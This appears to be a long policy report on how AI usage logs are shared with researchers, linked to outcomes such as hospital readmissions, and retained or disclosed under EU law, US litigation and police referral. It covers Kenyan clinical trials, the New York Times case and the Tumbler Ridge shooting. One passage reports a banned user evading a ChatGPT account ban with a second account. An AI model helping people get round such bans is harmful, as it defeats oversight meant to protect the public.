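### Should companies have to give access?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, considered several of these routes in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), two years before the pilot. The paper recommends that AI companies build tools for donating usage data, report on how people use their products, and try larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. It also recommends that social media platforms add information about AI to the tools they already offer researchers. Anthropic's pilot is roughly what CDT recommended on data sharing.

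A company can ignore a recommendation, or end a voluntary programme after an embarrassing paper. Mozilla's difficulties in studying YouTube led it to call for laws that require transparency about AI systems and protect independent researchers. It was writing about recommendation algorithms, before chatbots became popular, but the argument applies at least as well to chatbots because conversations with Claude, unlike YouTube videos, aren't public.

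Developers have some good reasons to be careful about what they release. Even a description of a cluster can reveal too much, and the Imperial College London team identified an open-source project from one. Publishing a successful way around a safeguard would help people repeat it. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. It attributes this to the measures that protected users' privacy and the researchers' independence, including legal and privacy review. If a law required the company to serve 300 groups instead of three, it would have to hire many more reviewers or check each release less thoroughly.

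Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for refusing access to usage data. The share of users who ask for legal advice may interest a competitor, but it won't help them build a better model. Outsiders also have trouble telling a real secret from an embarrassing fact when the company decides what counts as a secret. A regulator or court that could see the material would be better able to judge.

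### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has a law of this kind for large online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the company a request. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

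Unlike Anthropic in the pilot, the company doesn't choose the researchers. It can ask the regulator to change a request if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A private conversation with a chatbot fits the legal definition of a platform poorly, because a platform spreads its users' information to the public. Web search fits the law's categories more easily. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Because the number of users alone doesn't trigger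 the duty, researchers who want ChatGPT data need to check the Commission's public list of designated services before they apply.

Researchers have a better case if the chatbot is part of a platform that is already on the list, such as X, which includes the chatbot Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, so it evidently thinks the law covers those risks. A researcher could use the same reasoning to request data about Grok's use on X, though this would not automatically extend to Grok's separate app.

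Designation would also do little to help researchers study business use. A hospital that uses a model through an API is not using a public platform or search engine, so researchers still couldn't get its logs. If a developer has deleted a conversation or left the only copy with a customer, it can truthfully tell the regulator that it doesn't have the data.

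## How can usage records be matched to outcomes that someone else holds?

Neither Anthropic's pilot nor a public collection of chats shows what happened after a conversation ended. For example, a programmer may accept a code change that the company reverts a week later because it crashed the payment system. As with the hospital's discharge notes, the model's developer knows which version produced the answer and the deployer has the outcome record, so judging the model requires matching the two.

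### What separate totals leave open

Suppose a group of hospitals runs 1,000 sessions with its discharge-note assistant. The developer's log shows that 500 used version A of the model and 500 used version B. The hospitals know that 50 of the patients were soon readmitted. If x of those 50 sessions used version A, the failure rates are:

A: x / 500

B: (50 − x) / 500

Since x could be anything from 0 to 50, A's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. The totals fit a version A that never fails just as well as one that causes every failure. Matching the records session by session might give this:

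| | Ended badly | Ended well | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 460 | 8% |
| Version B | 10 | 490 | 2% |

The gap of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between the patients could still explain it, for example if the heart wards used version A and the eye clinics used version B. Assigning versions to sessions at random would rule that out.

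Bad matching can hide a real difference. If a fifth of the sessions were paired with outcomes at random, A's failure rate would appear as 7.4% and B's as 2.6%. Missing outcomes can distort the comparison more. If half of A's failures went to hospitals outside the group and were counted as successes, A's failure rate would appear as 4%.

A hospital that saves the model version with every draft can make this comparison without the developer's help. But with only 25 sessions on each version, it would expect two failures from A and one or none from B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty hospitals of that size would have to pool their results to see the pattern.

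### Ways to match the records

#### A shared case number

In the simplest method, the hospital's software generates a long random number for each session, sends it with the request and saves it in the patient's chart. The developer stores the number with the model version. Matching the records doesn't require the text of the conversation, so this can work under ZDR if the developer keeps the number as metadata.

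Only the hospital can trace the number to a patient. But if the developer still has the text, it may be able to recognise the patient from it, and would then learn something new about that person from a list of bad outcomes. It is safer for the developer to send the numbers and versions to the hospital, which learns nothing new about its patients.

#### Hashed user identifiers

OpenAI's API already has an optional field that could help with matching, though OpenAI designed it for detecting misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks deployers to send a "safety identifier", a string that stands for one user of their product, made by hashing the user's name or email address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that deployers can have warnings about an identifier sent to their own investigators, who can look up the user. Using the field can also help deployers keep their access. When OpenAI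 detects suspicious hacking activity on certain models from a customer without zero data retention (ZDR), it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if it can't tell the users apart.

A deployer could report outcomes under the same identifier, but the identifier represents the doctor, not the session. If a doctor has used both versions 50 times, a report that one of their patients was readmitted doesn't show which version wrote the note. To find out, the two sides would also have to compare times.

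Hashing gives weaker protection than it appears to, because the same address always produces the same hash. Anyone with a list of the hospital's 5,000 staff addresses could hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches a given hash. OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention using a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into each address so that only someone with the key can test guesses.

Keys also make it harder to detect misuse that spans several companies. Someone who misuses four companies' products under one email address could have the same plain hash at all four, which would let OpenAI connect the accounts. If each company used its own key, the four hashes would differ, and OpenAI couldn't use them to make that connection.

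#### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the records their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version works because two exponents can be applied in either order: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

1. The hospitals and the developer use the same public rule to turn each case number into a number h. The hospitals choose a secret exponent a, and the developer chooses a secret exponent b.
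2. The hospitals raise each of their 50 bad cases to the power a and send the results. The developer raises them to the power b, shuffles them and sends them back.
3. The developer raises each of its 500 version A cases to the power b and sends the results. The hospitals raise them to the power a.
4. The hospitals count the values that appear on both lists, and find 40.

Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the other side's secret. With a prime of 23, h = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, if the hospitals go first, they get 10 and the developer turns that into 14. If the developer goes first, it gets 17 and the hospitals also turn that into 14.

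The hospitals learn that 40 of their 50 bad cases used version A, but the shuffling keeps them from learning which 40. The developer learns only that there were 50 bad cases.

Whoever receives the count can cheat by submitting a list with one real case number and the rest invented. A count of 1 then reveals that the real case is also on the other party's list. This does little harm if the hospitals receive the count, because they would learn only which model version wrote a note. If the developer received it, repeated queries could reveal which patients had been readmitted.

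#### Data clean rooms

A data clean room is a system that joins two parties' records and releases only approved aggregate results. According to The Markup's *What Are Data Clean Rooms* (2023), a clean room can restrict what kinds of questions are asked, at what level of detail, by whom and for how long, and companies adopted clean rooms more widely after Apple and Google limited data collection from phones. AWS sells a clean room service that logs queries, restricts their output and can add noise for differential privacy.

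An operator that can read both sets of records may be able to undo the protection, and so may anyone who can change the rules. Attested hardware could limit what the operator sees, but it wouldn't help if the parties approved two reports that covered the same people except one.

A minimum group size can also hide the result that the hospitals want. Suppose the clean room releases nothing about groups of fewer than 100 patients. If the rule applies to the total number of patients treated with each version, the clean room can release both failure rates, because each version has 500 patients. If the rule applies to every number in the table, the clean room must withhold both failure counts, 40 and 10. If each patient appeared once, adding noise at ε = 1 would obscure less than withholding the counts, and the gap between the versions would still be obvious.

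### OpenAI's linked study of ChatGPT

For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a clean room so that they could study ChatGPT use in different occupations without reading anyone's messages. The later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan has the same title.

1. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. All came from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and Sherwood News' *Here’s how people are actually using ChatGPT* reports that they included only logged-in adults who had not opted out of training.
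2. Software removed personal information, and GPT-5 then labelled the messages. It could see up to ten earlier messages for context. The labels covered the topic, whether the message was for work, what the user wanted, and which of 332 work activities it fitted.
3. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on messages from the public WildChat collection. They never saw the ChatGPT messages themselves.
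4. To compare use across jobs and levels of education, they worked through a clean room. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* explains that an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only aggregate queries approved in advance.
5. The clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In the published table of activities by occupation, an "X" marks each result that the researchers had to withhold.

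The labels alone showed that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. The link to employment data showed that educated people in well-paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and that making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second among work activities in every occupation with enough data to rank at least two.

These results depend on labels that the model assigned without knowing the user's job. David Deming, one of the study's economists, acknowledges in the newsletter forklightning that knowing the job would probably have improved the model's guesses. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that not knowing it can matter a great deal. In the ChatGPT data, more than 15% of chats counted as editing written materials or documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.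 When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with figures based on Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot chats, no two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4.

A safety classifier without access to a user's job could mislabel a question about lethal doses, which might be routine from a toxicologist and alarming from someone else. Adding the job afterwards in a clean room doesn't correct the label. The classifier would need the job while it can still read the text, so it would have to handle more personal information.

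#### Other linked studies

Employment data describe the user rather than the effects of the AI's answer. OpenAI came closer to measuring an outcome in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which surveyed users through a pop-up and linked their responses to a user identifier. This let OpenAI compare heavy voice-mode users' responses with how they used ChatGPT, while it analysed the comparison group's responses only in aggregate. OpenAI didn't need a deployer's help because users reported their own feelings to it, but a pop-up survey isn't a reliable way to find out whether a patient went back to hospital.

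Linking can also shrink the sample. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked job titles and industries to ChatGPT Enterprise usage, and had suitable data for 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. Its analysis of work tasks also required classified messages at a set point in time, which left only 973 organisations. In a safety study, the organisations that drop out could be those with the worst records.

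Each fact added to a usage record makes it easier to re-identify the person. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a four-country study, linked donated chat histories to each donor's age, gender and country. Its software removed names on the donor's device, but the researchers warn that years of life events in the chats could still identify someone. They therefore offer other academics only part of the data, under an agreement that forbids re-identification.

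### Outcome studies in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence of what linking usage records to outcomes can add comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends a clinician's notes to an OpenAI model and returns advice. Another company, Easy Clinic of India, supplies the clinics' record system. OpenAI's API received de-identified notes from the visit, while the clinics and the researchers tracked whether the patient recovered.

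#### From bad advice to a harmed patient

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, they compared the original notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

| Record examined | Problem found | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's advice | 115 potentially harmful recommendations | 7.8% |
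| The clinician's final notes | 67 of those recommendations at least partly adopted | 4.6% |
| Follow-up of patients | No resulting harm found | 0% |

Someone with only the first record would have overestimated the harm and could not have known that clinicians adopted more than half of the dangerous advice. The absence of harmed patients is encouraging but not conclusive. If each of the 67 adopted recommendations had a 4% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no injuries.

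The final notes also contain evidence of benefit. In 118 visits, the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce a risk in the original notes. Someone logging only misuse would have no reason to record these changes.

#### Better notes, but similar patient outcomes

Penda and OpenAI then studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. OpenAI reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Fewer errors in care do not necessarily mean that noticeably more patients recover. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the study in full.

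*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinical officers used an AI decision support tool. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

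Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, but a modest benefit remains possible.

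The tool looked much better in the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. A developer that judged the product by its logs and the final notes would have expected a clearer benefit for patients than the trial found.

The raw failure rates were slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted rates were lower with it. This may be partly because clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. Anyone who uses matched records to compare model versions would face the same problem, and would need to know where each session took place.

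Only 13 visits could not be linked to a medical record. Losing touch with patients was a bigger risk to the result than failed matches. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients from the AI group and 29 from the other. These 90 people were fewer than 1% of the total, but there were only 196 known failures, so the result could change if most of the missing patients got worse.

Fourteen days is also too short to measure some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. The child may need surgery, and the benefit of finding the defect early might not appear for months or years.

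#### Rare harms

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but there were too few to tell whether it changed the risk. Detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Routine matching might reach that number at a reasonable cost. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024, so they would pass 100,000 in about four months. But they would have to keep assigning the tool at random and find out about admissions to hospitals that Penda doesn't run. A clinic's own records could miss the most serious outcomes for the same reason the developer's do.

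### Tasks that no one is assigned

In the Kenyan studies, researchers were responsible for joining the records, defining what counted as a failure and following up patients. An ordinary deployment may have no one assigned to these tasks.

Every system that handles a case first has to pass along the case number. If a hospital buys a model from a cloud host, the host may not pass the number to the developer. Even OpenAI's safety identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or sessions, so the deployer has to send them again each time.

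Matching also requires someone to keep the right records until the outcome appears. A 30-day retention period covers a readmission after three weeks but not a software fault that appears after two months. The model version and case number would be enough to count such faults, but an engineer would also need the text to find out what the model did wrong. Under ZDR, only the deployer could have kept that text.

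The hardest task to assign is the pooled comparison. Each hospital sees too few failures to compare versions on its own, the developer sees none, and the cloud host may know only how much each customer uses the model. OpenAI makes customers with Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for any moderation and reporting the law requires, but that duty doesn't obviously include telling other hospitals that version A gets more doses wrong.

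If the comparison did find a problem, the hospitals could stop using version A, but only the developer could repair the model. The cause might also be outside the model. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error in the record system gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The researchers report that the error was corrected promptly. Those clinicians' requests could have looked like any others to OpenAI. To spot such an error, a hospital group would need a list of who is supposed to have the tool, and someone with access to both the record system's settings and the model's logs.

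## Who can force logs to be kept, deleted or handed over?

In most deployments, nobody has to keep the logs until an outcome appears, or to report what went wrong to the company that supplied the system. The EU's AI Act will require both for some systems. EU data protection law limits how long companies may keep the same records, and courts and the police sometimes want records that a company had promised to delete or keep private.

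### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools that rank job applicants and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Suppose a hotel chain screens applicants with a tool from a software company, and the tool sends each CV to a language model. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, because it sells the finished system under its own name, and the hotel chain is the deployer. The model's developer is only a supplier unless it sells such a tool itself.

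| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, pass on incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
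| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | August 2026, on paper |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to regulators | August 2026, on paper |

The law gives little detail about what a log must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the recorded events must help people spot new risks and monitor the system in use. The law sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted people: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For the hotel's tool, a log of times, versions, scores and errors might be enough. Such a log would be good for applicants' privacy, but nobody could use it to find out why the model marked down a particular CV.

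#### Each party keeps what it controls

The provider and the deployer each have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces this wording for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has it for deployers. The software company therefore probably has to keep the logs if the tool runs on its servers, and the hotel chain probably has to if it runs the tool on its own machines.

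The Act therefore leaves custody of the logs divided. Neither article requires the model's developer to store anything for someone else's hiring tool, so a developer can keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), and a software company that wants the text has to save its own copy. The two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply. But if a cloud host holds the logs and deletes them after a month, the software company and the hotel chain might both argue that they never controlled the logs.

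#### Passing on outcomes and incidents

Providers will have to study how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and deployers have a separate duty to inform the provider where relevant. This comes close to making providers responsible for comparing data pooled from many deployers, which no single hospital could do. A software company with 200 hotel customers could find a fault that appeared only once or twice at each. But the Act contains no shared case number or common format for outcomes, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template. Police forces don't have to pass on sensitive operational data, so the provider of a face recognition system may never learn of a false match that led to an arrest.

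If the hotel chain discovers the tool has been illegally rejecting everyone over 50, it must immediately tell the software company and then the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the software company has at most 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and tell regulators before altering the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find.

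If a hospital's assistant counted as a medical device, a wrong dose from it would be reported through the separate system for medical devices, because the AI Act's incident reports on such devices cover only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

#### Postponed dates and old systems

The logging duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems like the hiring tool and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

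The amendment did not delay the monitoring and incident reporting duties, which formally began in August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because the article that defines which systems are high-risk also does not apply until the later dates.

If the software company starts selling its tool before December 2027, the rules will apply only once it significantly changes the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Companies that build on language models often replace the model every few months, so their exemption could end soon if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

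#### Orders to retain data

The amendment also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, the power to order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office's inspectors can copy records, and the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. These powers apply mainly to systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

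The AI Office's power to order retention might not fully cover logs held by customers. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool to a hotel chain and stored the records in the chain's cloud account, the AI Office could order OpenAI to retain data, but the hotel chain would answer to a national regulator. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, explains that providers must also give national regulators access to logs during an inquiry.

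### The GDPR's limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records about identifiable people. It allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep it only as long as those purposes require. People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on (Open Casebook, *AI Regulation*).

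Suppose the new rules are in force, and Ana writes to the hotel chain two months after it turned her down, asking it to erase everything about her.

- The hotel chain kept a copy of her CV in case another job came up. It has to delete this copy, because Ana no longer wants to be considered.
- The screening tool's log is still within the six-month minimum. The hotel chain can probably keep it, because the right to erasure has an exception for data that EU or national law obliges a company to process.
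- After six months, the hotel chain needs another reason to keep the log, such as a discrimination claim that Ana has brought.
- It can't use the log to train a better screening tool just because the law made it keep the log.

It is unclear how the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs fits with the GDPR. The minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the July amendment confirms that the Act does not generally override the GDPR. But the GDPR has an exception for legal duties such as the six-month minimum, so if both laws are read literally, each makes an exception for the other. The most workable reading is that companies must keep some log for at least six months, while the GDPR limits how much personal data it contains and who can see it.

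TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* proposes a simpler division, in which the GDPR governs personal data and the AI Act governs the long-term storage of records that aren't personal. This works for technical documentation but not for many logs. For example, a face recognition log has to include the picture that produced a match, which is personal data because it shows someone's face.

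In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor noted in a joint opinion on the amendment that the Board and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws (EDPB and EDPS). In June, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said a draft was likely soon and a final version possible by the end of the year. Until the guidelines are final, companies have to defend their own choice of retention period.

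#### Sensitive data and unidentifiable records

To find out whether the tool discriminates, the hotel chain may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The July amendment lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if anonymised or synthetic data isn't enough. Deployers must also keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. Each hotel company can therefore test the tool on its own applicants, but 20 of them can't rely on this permission to pool the sensitive records. They might still be able to pool anonymous totals.

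Separating records can also make the right to erasure harder to use. If the software company stores Ana's results under a random case number and only the hotel chain can connect that number to her, the software company can't find her record from her name. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more information just to identify someone, so Ana would need to get the number from the hotel chain to have her results erased.

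### The New York Times case against OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and have sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the chatbot reproduces their articles. The dispute over these logs shows that a court can override a company's deletion policy.

- May 2025: Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased themselves. The order also covered temporary chats, which OpenAI usually deletes within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments and the GDPR.
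- Late September 2025: the duty to keep preserving chats ended, according to the company blog Cyberwerksuite.
- November 7, 2025: Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that the Times had first asked for 120 million and that OpenAI had itself offered 20 million.
- December 2, 2025: Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users, given the de-identification and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with the evidence.
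- January 5, 2026: District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decisions, which also gave the conversations to a second group of plaintiffs, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts.
- March 9, 2026: Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she had not yet decided whether to penalise OpenAI, as the plaintiffs had asked.

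OpenAI's main objection was that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant. Its November 24 *Memorandum of law* (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

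That proposal resembles developers' arrangements for research, in which the company keeps the text and releases only selected results. In a lawsuit, however, the other side can't check what the company's search missed. The plaintiffs also need the irrelevant conversations if they want to measure how often ChatGPT reproduces an article, because calculating that rate requires the total number of conversations.

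MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". The balance depends partly on how well OpenAI removes identifying details. If it failed in one in 1,000 of the 20 million conversations, 20,000 could still identify someone. The protective order lowers the risk by barring the plaintiffs from publishing the chats or using them for other purposes, but it doesn't make a recognisable conversation anonymous. The plaintiffs are entitled to the text of users' messages, which the economists who studied ChatGPT for OpenAI never saw.

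The March order is also relevant to safety, because finding out what a model did before its developer added a safeguard requires earlier logs. If OpenAI had deleted all of those logs, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on the company's description of how ChatGPT used to behave.

#### Records in a customer's cloud account

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said this was because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. An order to stop deleting records cannot preserve records a company never stored, so a customer who chose ZDR in 2024 to avoid leaks also kept its data out of an unrelated lawsuit.

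No one has tested whether the same protection covers the records that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep in customers' cloud accounts, and neither company has addressed the question. Under US federal rules, one side in a lawsuit can demand documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and courts in New York have interpreted "control" to include the practical ability to obtain a document.

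A plaintiff could point out that OpenAI's software opens the records, and that OpenAI keeps an index of them and bars customers from deleting them early. OpenAI could answer that the records are stored in an account the customer owns, that its staff can't open them, and that a customer who holds an encryption key can block the software's access. The outcome might therefore differ between customers of the same service, depending on whether they manage their own keys.

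A judge might also order OpenAI to preserve the records without reading them, for example by having its software stop setting a 30-day expiry date on new records. Customers would then have to store and protect more records, even though they were not part of the lawsuit.

Even if a court decided that OpenAI had no control over the records, a plaintiff could subpoena the customer. Searching the records of 500 customers would take 500 subpoenas, and each customer could object. Customer custody would therefore make a broad search like the one in the Times case much more expensive, but a plaintiff could still seek any single customer's records. It would not protect a hospital from a lawsuit by its own patient, because the hospital clearly has the records.

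### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Developers also have to decide whether to give conversations to the police when no court has asked for them. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

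OpenAI said it found the account through automated tools and human investigators who look for people using its models to further violence (CJDC-TV, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*). The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence.

About a dozen employees then reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. These details come from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of press reports by Edelson, a law firm that is pressing OpenAI for answers. OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral. Its internal policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the conversations did not show one.

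The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A company needs to keep some information about banned users to recognise them when they return, so deleting everything about a closed account would make bans easier to evade.

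The day after the shooting, OpenAI held a meeting it had already arranged with provincial officials. The province says the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker at the meeting and asked for a police contact a day later, according to Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in a statement, quoted in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

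#### What OpenAI changed

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives in Ottawa and later called the meeting disappointing. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote in a letter on February 26 that the company would report the attacker's first account to the police if it discovered the account now. OpenAI attributed this to changes it had already made to its referral policy and promised further steps, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). A spokesperson for AI minister Evan Solomon said the government was reviewing the letter.

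O'Leary's assurance concerns one account whose owner is now known to have been dangerous. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts OpenAI reports to the police under the new policy, and how often the police find a real threat. OpenAI had defended its higher threshold partly by arguing that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family. That concern is real, because a lower threshold brings more such visits and most people who write about violence never commit any.

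More logging would not have changed the decision in June 2025. OpenAI already had the conversations, and the people who read them apparently disagreed about what the text meant. The police might have known things OpenAI didn't, such as whether the user had access to guns, but OpenAI would have had to share the chats for the police to combine the two.

OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing to organisations that use its API, but not to people with personal ChatGPT accounts. Under this arrangement, its staff would have even less information. Suppose a school runs a chatbot this way and a student describes a shooting. OpenAI could not tell from the alert's category and severity whether the threat was imminent. The school would see the full alert, and it might know the student and be able to call the police the same day. But if nobody at the school read the alert, OpenAI would have no conversation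 to give the police.
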